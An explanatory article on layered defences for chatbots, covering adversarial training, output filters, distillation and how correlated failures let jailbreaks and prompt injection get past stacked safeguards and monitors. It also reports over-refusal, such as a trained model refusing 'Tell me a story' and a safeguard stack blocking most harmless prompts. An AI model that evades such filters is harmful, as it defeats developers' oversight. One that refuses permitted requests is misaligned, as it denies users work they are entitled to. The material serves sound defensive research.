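# Hybrid defences for generative models: adversarial training combined with output filters and distillation

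## The three layers and how they are measured

A hybrid defence for a generative model combines adversarial training, an output filter and distillation. Developers use it so that a chatbot or image generator withholds material they have ruled out, such as fraud scripts or malware, but still answers ordinary requests. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it behaves safely on them. An output filter separately checks what the model produces and can block it before or while the user sees it. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model.

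Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that poses as a bank and collects passwords. A model with ordinary safety training will usually refuse. The user then rewrites the request as a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get help that the model was trained to refuse. If adversarial training covered this sort of attack, the model refuses again. If not, it starts writing the email. It may still stop after a sentence or two, which some training methods aim for. Otherwise, the output filter scores the text and either blocks it or lets it through to the user. Distillation happens earlier and adds no separate check at this stage. It may have taught the model to refuse, or reduced the filter's compute enough to run it on every reply.

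*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences into three kinds: endogenous defences change the model itself, exogenous defences put rules and constraints on its input or output, and hybrids combine the two. The survey gives a section to each of six techniques, including adversarial training and content filtering but not distillation, and only a sentence to hybrids. Newer surveys either keep the distinction between internal and external defences, as *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) does, or sort defences by the stage at which they act, as *SoK* (2026) does.

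According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), a guardrail outside the model works on any model without modification and acts at runtime, while a defence that developers build in during training stays fixed and adapts poorly to new threats. The advantage of a well-trained model is that its robustness is built in, whereas many other defences add extra model calls to every query, an overhead that *SoK* stresses.

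### Adversarial training

For language models, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set out an objective with two nested steps, an attacker's and a trainer's:

$$W_\theta(x) = \max_{x' \in A(x)} \Pr\big[h(x,y)=1\big] \;\text{ with } y \text{ drawn from } \pi_\theta(x'), \qquad \min_\theta \; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D} W_\theta(x).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request from a collection $D$, and $A(x)$ is the set of altered prompts an attacker can make from it while keeping its intent. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, samples a reply $y$ to the altered prompt $x'$. The function $h$ is 1 if the reply helps with the original request and 0 otherwise. $W_\theta(x)$ is the attacker's best chance of getting help with $x$. The inner maximisation searches for the altered prompt most likely to get help, and the outer minimisation changes the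 weights to reduce that chance. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it with a known attack, and the result depends on how strong that attack is.

Since $h$ is a yes-or-no verdict on a finished reply, trainers usually replace it with something a gradient can work on. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe a common loss with three terms:

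$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

Minimising the loss makes a safe answer $y$ more likely under the attack $\delta$, makes the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ less likely, and preserves the model's normal answers $y_u$ to ordinary prompts $x_u$. Mazeika and colleagues, whose R2D2 method introduced this approach in 2024, found that without the last term a model can end up refusing every prompt.

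The inner search uses most of the compute in adversarial training. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because an attacker has to replace whole words or tokens. An attack that appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ options, and the search must run the model for each one it tries. The weights also keep changing during training, so the most damaging prompt found earlier may no longer be the most damaging. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 used about 2,570 passes through the model to build a single adversarial example.

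Their alternative was to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. Unlike words, these numbers can be changed by small amounts. Ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model, produced a usable attack. On one graphics processor, a weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2, although R2D2's batch was four times as large. The perturbed embeddings correspond to no actual text, so the method relies on the assumption that a model which stays safe throughout a neighbourhood of embeddings will also stay safe on the real prompts inside it.

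Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal representations rather than its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this approach because nobody can search all inputs exhaustively, and it doesn't require an input that triggers the failure. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part $f_\theta$ that turns text into activations and a part $g_\theta$ that turns activations into a reply. The adversary adds a bounded perturbation $\delta$ to the activations, chosen to make a specific harmful reply likely. The trainer then updates the weights so that $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$ gives the harmless reply instead. The researchers hypothesised that a network represents concepts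 more abstractly in its middle layers, so a perturbation there comes closer to whatever produces the unwanted behaviour.

Their version needed 9 times the passes of plain refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. It reduced processor time about 36-fold relative to R2D2, much less than the ratio of passes suggests. Text attacks still require a lot of computation, which *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives as the reason for working in embedding space. For suffix attacks, searching only for short suffixes might reduce that computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments indicating that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes quadratically longer.

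Xhonneux and colleagues found that safety against nudged embeddings carried over to real text for the attacks they tried. Across variants of one small model, the two kinds of loss had a correlation of 0.99. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a large exception. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, with embedding attacks and then tested it on 100 harmful behaviours. Optimised suffixes elicited 4% of these behaviours, while prompts that a diffusion language model had written to fit a harmful answer elicited 88%.

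Their explanation is that the inner search explores only the area around the training prompts, while a request in the past tense or in another language can lie far from all of them. They generated many more natural prompts and ran the embedding attack around each. The share of behaviours that at least one attack could break then fell to 36%. Both parts were needed, as the new prompts without the embedding attack left the share at 88%.

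### The output filter

A filter computes a score $s(x,y)$, for example between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the response when $s(x,y) \ge c$ for some threshold $c$. Some filters read only the response $y$. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt $x$, which helps with replies such as "yes, but double the amount" that mean nothing alone. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Other designs use less compute, such as activation probes, which read the main model's internal activations, and cascades, in which a filter that needs little compute passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A filter can also have the response revised instead of blocked.

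Cui and colleagues divide filters into rule-based and learned ones. Fixed rules become less effective once attackers change their wording. Learned filters handle new phrasing better but depend on how well their training data represent harmful content, and they too flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Lowering the threshold $c$ catches more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests blocks ten thousand of them, so a filter's detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

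A filter that waits for the finished response can score the complete text, but the user either sees nothing until the model finishes or reads text that the system may later withdraw. A streaming filter scores the response as it grows, computing $s(x, y_{1:t})$ after each token or chunk, and stops generation the first time the score reaches the threshold. The user waits less, and the system avoids generating the rest of a response it would have blocked anyway.

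Streaming makes filtering harder because a harmful answer often starts like a harmless one, and text the user has already read can't be withdrawn. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of 200 checks had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 18% of harmless responses would trigger at least one. The real figure should be lower because successive checks cover much of the same text, but a threshold tuned on finished responses still can't simply be reused for a streaming filter.

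### Distillation and its three jobs

A classifier ends in raw scores $z_i$, one for each possible label, and converts them into probabilities. Distillation usually softens these with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Take a teacher that gives a response the raw scores 5 for "safe", 2 for "borderline" and 0 for "unsafe". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%, and a student learns little beyond the top label. At $T=4$ they become 57%, 27% and 16%, and the student can also pick up that the teacher found this response much nearer to borderline than to unsafe. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $k$ for the correct label, the standard loss is

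$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_k(1) \;+\; \lambda\, T^2 \sum_i q_i(T)\log\frac{q_i(T)}{p_i(T)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the true label against the teacher's predictions. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradients of the second term by a factor of about $T^2$. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens, and the comparison repeats at every position in the text. Some methods swap $p$ and $q$ in the sum. Others train the student on text generated by the teacher instead of on probabilities, which requires no access to the teacher's raw scores.

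In a hybrid defence, distillation can teach the main model safe behaviour without making it smaller. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student given a different prompt. The teacher receives the plain harmful request, which it refuses, while the student receives the attacked version. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each point in the reply the student has begun, even when that reply opens by complying. The method excludes requests that the teacher would comply with in plain form, because imitating the teacher on those would not make the student safer.

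Distillation can also shrink the main model, with a large model as teacher and a smaller one as student. Developers do this to cut computing costs, and the safety concern is whether the student keeps the teacher's refusals as well as its skills. A third use is to shrink the filter, which must still separate harmful from harmless text at a workable threshold, in both adversarial text and everyday traffic.

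Evidence for one of these uses of distillation does not carry over to the others. A self-distilled model that resists more jailbreaks has been trained on jailbreaks, while a chatbot distilled to reduce running costs may not have been. That smaller chatbot may match its teacher on exam questions but have lost refusals that those questions don't test. A compact filter can agree with a large one on 99% of ordinary messages while the remaining 1% contains most of the attacks. The claim that distillation preserves safety therefore can't be judged true or false without knowing which model was shrunk or trained, and on what data.

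### Attacks and what counts as success

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Cui and colleagues attribute this weakness to over-reliance on input prompts and to flaws in how models parse them. The resulting output can look harmless, such as a forwarded calendar entry, so a filter for harmful text may miss it.

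Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, that obtain the forbidden behaviour. The choice between those two units changes the number enormously. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count by behaviour. With $N$ harmful behaviours, and $h_{iaj}=1$ if attempt $j$ of attack $a$ succeeds on behaviour $i$, they report

$$\mathrm{ASR}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j h_{iaj}, \qquad \mathrm{BoA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{a,j} h_{iaj}.$$

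The second quantity, best-of-attacks, counts a behaviour as broken if any attempt by any attack succeeds. A per-attempt success rate can hide how many behaviours remain breakable. In the study's own training data, attacks on the untrained Qwen2.5-14B, another open-weight model, succeeded in 32,894 of about 228,000 attempts (14%) and broke 99 of 100 behaviours. After one round of training, the per-attempt rate fell to 1.3%, but the attacks still broke 98 behaviours.

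Another model usually judges whether a reply is harmful. Akhondzadeh and colleagues and Hu and colleagues use StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each reply from 0 to 1, and count any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. In one case, the judge gave 0.56 to a blog post arguing that gambling addicts should never take payday loans, because the request had been for a post recommending them. Sheshadri and colleagues used a version of the same judge and estimated by hand that, in some cases, most of the successes it reported were false positives.

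Even with the behaviours, the judge and the threshold held constant, two laboratories can disagree about the same model. Hu and colleagues released a Qwen2.5-14B that they had adversarially trained, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested it again with their own code:

| Measure (100 behaviours) | Hu and colleagues | Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 5% | 6% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | 0% | 35% |
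| Random perturbation (best-of-N) | 2% | 1% |
| Plain request, sampled repeatedly | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts from a diffusion model | 14% | 11% |
| Best-of-attacks | 18% | 44% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from PAIR, where the second team's implementation was a more effective attack. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and a rate of zero means only that a particular search found nothing within its budget.

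The floor is most informative when the attack is adaptive, meaning developed against the defended system rather than an undefended copy. The retest used the same set of about a thousand diffusion prompts per behaviour for every model, so a low score shows resistance to that fixed set. An adaptive attack on a hybrid defence targets the model and filter together, and a test that switches either off measures a system that is easier or harder to attack than the one people use.

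Over-refusal is refusing or blocking a harmless request. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Researchers report the compliance rate, which is the share of these prompts that the model answers. After adversarial training, Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 46% in the figures of Hu and colleagues and from 84% to 50% in the retest. The two teams' figures differ by nine percentage points even before adversarial training, so compliance rates are safest to compare within one paper.

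Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning reveal almost nothing about whether a model refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that these tests usually run without the chat format of real conversations, so a model may score respectably while refusing most requests in that format. The R2D2 model they examined refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they phrased the same request politely. It had apparently learned to refuse commands because most harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way.

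In a hybrid system, the filter adds its own errors to the model's. If the model refuses a share $r$ of harmless requests, and the filter blocks a share $b$ of the harmless answers that remain, the system fails to answer a share $r + (1-r)b$ of harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% and the filter blocks 2%, the total is 6.9%, which does not appear in either component's own test results.

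## What theory predicts when defences are stacked

An attack on a hybrid defence succeeds only if the model complies and the filter then misses the reply. With $M$ for the model complying and $F$ for the filter missing, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(M \text{ and } F) = P(M)\,P(F \mid M).$$

Here $P(F \mid M)$ is the filter's miss rate on the replies this model writes when an attack beats it. A developer who tests the filter by itself on a general collection of harmful text measures the average miss rate, $P(F)$. Multiplying the two averages is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that $P(F \mid M) = P(F)$ and the filter misses attacks that beat the model at the same rate as attacks in general.

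The protection gained by adding a filter to the model depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter misses 5% of harmful replies when each is tested alone. If the failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attacks get through. If the filter instead misses half of the replies to attacks that succeed against the model, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% get through, ten times as many, even though the individual test results are the same.

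When both averages describe the same set of attacks, 5% is also the ceiling, since an attack that passes both layers must be among the 5% that pass the filter. Even there the filter is worth having, because 10% would get through without it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, make the same point in general terms: correlation shrinks the benefit of another layer but doesn't remove it, provided the new layer blocks something the old one let through. They write the gap between the product and the true figure as a correlation $\rho$:

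$$P(M \text{ and } F) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}, \qquad p = P(M),\; q = P(F).$$

In the invented example, the share that gets through reaches 5% when the correlation is about 0.69, the highest possible between events with rates of 10% and 5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the share from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates predicts an even lower combined rate as layers are added, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the product as an estimate to compute and then correct where failures aren't independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together.

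### Why layers fail on the same attacks

The failures of two layers can be correlated even if the layers share no code or data, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. The idea comes from software reliability, where engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the insight that inputs vary in difficulty, and that this variation alone makes the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

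Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried the argument over to a pair of intrusion detectors. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that detectors A and B miss a specific attack $x$, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the averages over all attacks. Even if the two misses are independent for each specific attack, the chance that both miss the next, unknown attack is

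$$\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}\big(\theta_A(x), \theta_B(x)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the attacks that often get past A also tend to get past B. The same formula applies to a model and its filter. The table below again uses invented figures. It splits attacks into ordinary and disguised ones and compares two filters with the same average.

| | Share of attacks | Model complies | Filter A misses | Filter B misses |
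|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 90% | 2% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Disguised attacks | 10% | 82% | 41% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Attacks that pass model and filter | | | 3.4% | 0.14% |

With filter A, almost seven times as many attacks get through as the product of the averages predicts. With filter B, fewer get through than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible in theory when developers build the software versions by different methods. Littlewood and Strigini recommend aiming for this by making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others, which requires miss rates for each kind of attack, not just a single average.

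Failure rates for each kind of attack also set an upper limit on the share of attacks that pass both layers, without assuming that the layers fail independently. Within each kind, that share can't exceed the smaller of the two layers' failure rates. Adding up these limits gives at most 1.85% for filter B, compared with 5% for filter A.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered guardrails, warns that layers also fail together when they share training data, a base model or policy categories. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models pick the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, agreement was higher between models from the same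 company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures, so using a filter from a different company may not help much.

Copies of one model add very little to each other. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, and ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for code, where a majority vote among five programs from different models gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if their errors had been independent. These studies make it likely that filter errors are correlated too, but they tested exam questions, forecasts and programs rather than jailbreaks, so they don't show how strong the correlation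 would be.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured checks on the actions of AI agents, such as a command that deletes a database. Of 1,119 labelled actions, the checks should have blocked 560. Two language models acting as judges, both from one company, each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a judge from another company had no clear advantage over adding a second judge from the same company.

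The rules and the judges work differently, which probably explains why their errors overlap so little. But the rules aren't a good layer everywhere, since they missed 53% on a collection of cloud-computing actions they were not written for. Yang found no correlation between the rules' failures and the judges', but couldn't establish that they fail independently, and nobody was adapting attacks to the checks. Differences in difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the method.

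An additional set of cloud rules in the same study cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. Every combination of three judges already caught all of the newly caught actions, so the extra rules did not improve the stack as a whole. Adversarial training could also fail to improve a stack in this way. In the invented case where 5% of attacks get through, training might halve the model's compliance from 10% to 5%, but only by stopping attacks that the filter would have blocked anyway. The filter would then miss every remaining success, and 5% of attacks would still get through.

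Distillation can create the overlap directly. If developers train a filter on labels from the model it guards, and that model mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one, the filter learns the same mistake and passes the harmful replies the model is most likely to write. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when one model graded others. It overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. An activation probe depends even more closely on the guarded model, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report signs that probes and separate classifiers complement each other.

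### When the attacker chooses

All these averages assume that attacks arrive in a fixed mix. An attacker who knows about the disguised kind in the table will send only that kind, and with filter A, 0.82 × 0.41 = 34% of these attacks get through. With filter B, 0.4% get through, until the attacker finds a kind that the table doesn't list. In the notation above, the attacker looks for the maximum of $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$ over $x$ rather than the average that the defender has computed.

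Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes and a filter that looks for improbable text. They used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately on 100 harmful behaviours, and then to attack the assembled system. One probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the search's 300 optimised prompts.

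The guard model blocked nearly everything in that search, so the two researchers also ran the other six safeguards without it:

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attack success rate (by behaviour) |
|---|---|
| Strongest safeguard alone | 65% |
| Behaviours that broke all six in separate tests | 47% |
| All six assembled and attacked together | 57% |

Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%. Counting the behaviours that broke every safeguard is a more careful estimate, because it allows for some behaviours being easier to elicit, but it was still too low. It was also too low on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, where it predicted 1.3% and the attack achieved 6.3%. On Vicuna, none of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than the stronger of the two alone.

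Attack success against one safeguard correlated with success against another at between 0.49 and 0.65, excluding the guard model. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard correlated at 0.62, and adjusting for the difficulty of each behaviour removed 71% of the association. The study therefore can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond some behaviours being easy to obtain from Vicuna.

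A filter's miss rate also depends on the attack method. With the guard model in place, the automated search succeeded on 3% of behaviours. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded on 19%, although it tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. Using the 3% in the joint-failure formula would understate the risk from an attacker who uses the second method.

### Repeated attempts

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

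$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching 99% takes about 920 tries at 0.5% but only 90 at 5%, so correlated layers reduce the number of tries needed by roughly 90%.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which is plausible for someone who moves from one forbidden request to the next and will accept any answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates that case from repeated tries at a single request, because some requests succeed more easily than others. In an extreme case, one request in 200 might always work and the others never. The average success rate would still be 0.5%, but 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen request would have only a 0.5% chance of any success.

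A less extreme model gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. With parameters 0.5 and 99.5, the average is again 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries at a random request succeeds is about 70%. The chance that every try fails shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this kind of pattern in real data. For any one prompt, failure became exponentially rarer with more tries, but the average over many prompts improved more slowly, as a power of the number of tries. One Llama model was an exception for jailbreaks, because too few prompts had very low success rates against it.

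An output filter also makes repeated attempts less independent, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. Repeating a request therefore helps the attacker only if the model words its reply differently or the attacker changes the prompt.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a single refusal doesn't rule out a harmful answer to the same request later, and recommends reporting failure rates for several numbers of attempts. When the researchers repeated unchanged requests, the success rate was 100% when scored by a check for refusal phrases, but 50% when scored by a model that read the answers. Repeated attempts compound the judge's mistakes as well as the defence's. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success in 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time.

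### Harmless traffic

Every layer has to fail for an attack to succeed, but one layer is enough to refuse a harmless request. If layer $i$ wrongly refuses a share $f_i$ of harmless requests, the share $R$ that the whole system refuses satisfies

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; R \;\le\; \sum_i f_i, \qquad R = 1 - \prod_i (1-f_i) \text{ if the errors are independent.}$$

For the earlier example of a model that refuses 5% and a filter that blocks 2%, these limits are 5% and 7%. Ten independent layers at 1% each would refuse 9.6% of harmless requests. Overlap lowers the total, since two layers that refuse the same harmless requests together refuse few more than one would alone. This conflicts with the advice to choose dissimilar layers, which catch more attacks but also tend to refuse different harmless requests.

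These limits assume that each layer behaves in the stack as it does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed found otherwise when they sent 100 harmless prompts to Vicuna with all seven safeguards in place. When the safeguards were tested separately, the worst refused 39% of the prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 81%. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or its context before the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. A filter that only reads and blocks shouldn't interact in this way, so the limits suit it better.

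Even a very low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.00001 \times 0.95}{0.00001 \times 0.95 + 0.99999 \times 0.0005} \approx 1.9\%.$$

If 100 of ten million requests are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% means it also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. That rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of all live traffic. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

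Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking one reply in 2,000 may be tolerable, but closing an account after a single flag would punish about 50 innocent users for each guilty one. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, note that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, so even modest false-alarm rates can make a safeguard unusable. They add that a badly calibrated classifier can rank attacks above harmless prompts on average and still score many attacks below a strict threshold. Its detection rate at a 0.05% false-alarm rate could therefore be far lower than its overall accuracy suggests.

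A cascade raises the share of harmful requests reaching its second filter only to the extent that its first stage removes harmless ones. If the first stage passes on every harmful request and 10% of the harmless ones, harmful requests make up about one in 10,000 of what the more compute-intensive second filter receives, so that filter still has to be extremely precise.

### What the formulas leave out

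The formulas count a vague paragraph and a complete set of instructions as equal successes, although the harm they could do is very different. Getting past a filter can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Estimating harm would mean weighting each attack by the quality of the answer it obtains, which could change how two defences rank.

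They also treat each request in isolation, although a provider can review an account's history. An attacker who triggers the filter on 5% of tries has about an 88% chance of at least three flags in 100 tries. For an ordinary user with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the chance over the same number of requests is about one in 50,000, assuming that false alarms are independent. They often aren't, since some users, such as toxicologists, regularly ask about sensitive topics. Reviewing accounts can still stop a long series of attempts that no single verdict would have stopped, but it can't retract an answer the attacker has already received.

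The formulas also leave out how much effort an attack takes. Littlewood and Strigini compare an attacker who must guess a separate password for each of several servers with one who finds a defect common to all of them. The passwords multiply the work by the number of servers, but with the shared defect, each extra server adds almost none. Stacked safeguards can resemble either case, depending on whether a method that beats the model needs further work to beat the filter. Attacks also take less effort once someone has found a working method, because others can reuse it until the developer fixes the hole. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what happens afterwards. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people who found a method that worked on all eight forbidden questions took an average of 27 hours against an older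 pair of filters. The only person who found one against an exchange classifier took 100 hours.

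## Experiments that join adversarial training and distillation

### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Researchers used distillation to defend image classifiers years before they tried it on chatbots. An attacker who wants a classifier to misread an image typically computes gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, and then changes the pixels that matter most. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, a method for shrinking those gradients. The developer trains a teacher at a high temperature, trains a student of the same size on the teacher's softened probabilities at the same temperature, and then runs the student at a temperature of 1.

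Papernot and colleagues expected the softened labels to produce a smoother model, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. In their experiments, attack success fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The best settings reduced the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the method also stopped a second kind of gradient attack.

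Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the method had hidden the gradients without making the network any harder to fool. Training at temperature $T$ softens the probabilities but still rewards confident answers, so the network compensates by making its raw scores about $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the scores stay large, which pushes every probability very close to 0 or 1. For a label with probability $p_i$ and raw score $z_i$, the gradient is

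$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i),$$

and this approaches zero at both ends.

Multiplying the raw scores 5, 2 and 0 from the earlier example by 100 gives the second label a probability of about $10^{-130}$ at $T=1$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero, so a gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradients without changing which label has the highest score, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

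Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores and made two smaller changes, and their attack then made the distilled network classify 96.4% of images as a chosen wrong digit, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network more vulnerable, but it gives no sign that distillation protected it either. They advised designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. The documentation page *art.defences.transformer.evasion* of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, still presents defensive distillation as a way to get "a robuster classifier" and doesn't mention that it has been defeated.

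### Distilling from a robust teacher

A student that copies a fragile teacher is usually just as fragile. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled an ordinary classifier that was right on 94.75% of CIFAR-10 images but on none of them under attack. The students also scored zero under attack. The researchers then tried adversarially trained teachers, and developed a training method in which the student sees an attacked image while the teacher sees the clean one:

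$$\min_\theta\; \operatorname{mean}_{(x,k)}\Big[\lambda T^2\, D\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\, q(x)\big) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\log p_{\theta,k}(x)\Big].$$

Here $q(x)$ is the teacher's softened prediction for the clean image $x$, $p_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the student's prediction for the attacked image, and $D$ measures the divergence between them. The perturbation $\delta$ changes each pixel slightly, in whatever way most increases the student's error. The last term trains the student to give the correct label $k$ on the clean image, but most of the experiments set $\lambda=1$, which removes it.

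The table gives results for a small network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The medium teacher's robust accuracy was 44.5%, and the large teacher's was 56.6%.

| How the small network was trained | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.5% | 46.9% |
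| Plain distillation, medium robust teacher | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Plain distillation, large robust teacher | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Robust distillation, medium robust teacher | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust distillation, large robust teacher | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| Robust distillation, medium ordinary teacher | 84.2% | 44.6% |

Plain distillation did not reliably transfer robustness. The large teacher was more robust than the medium teacher, but its student was much less robust than the medium teacher's student. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10, a student of a robust teacher had only 1.3% robust accuracy after plain distillation, compared with 27.6% after robust distillation.

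Most of the gain came from attacking the student during training. A student distilled from a teacher with no robustness still reached 44.6% robust accuracy, and using a robust teacher of the same design added about six points. The medium teacher's student was more robust than the teacher. Robust distillation took about 41 hours of training, the same as adversarial training without a teacher. The small network needs about 1.4% as much arithmetic per image as the large teacher.

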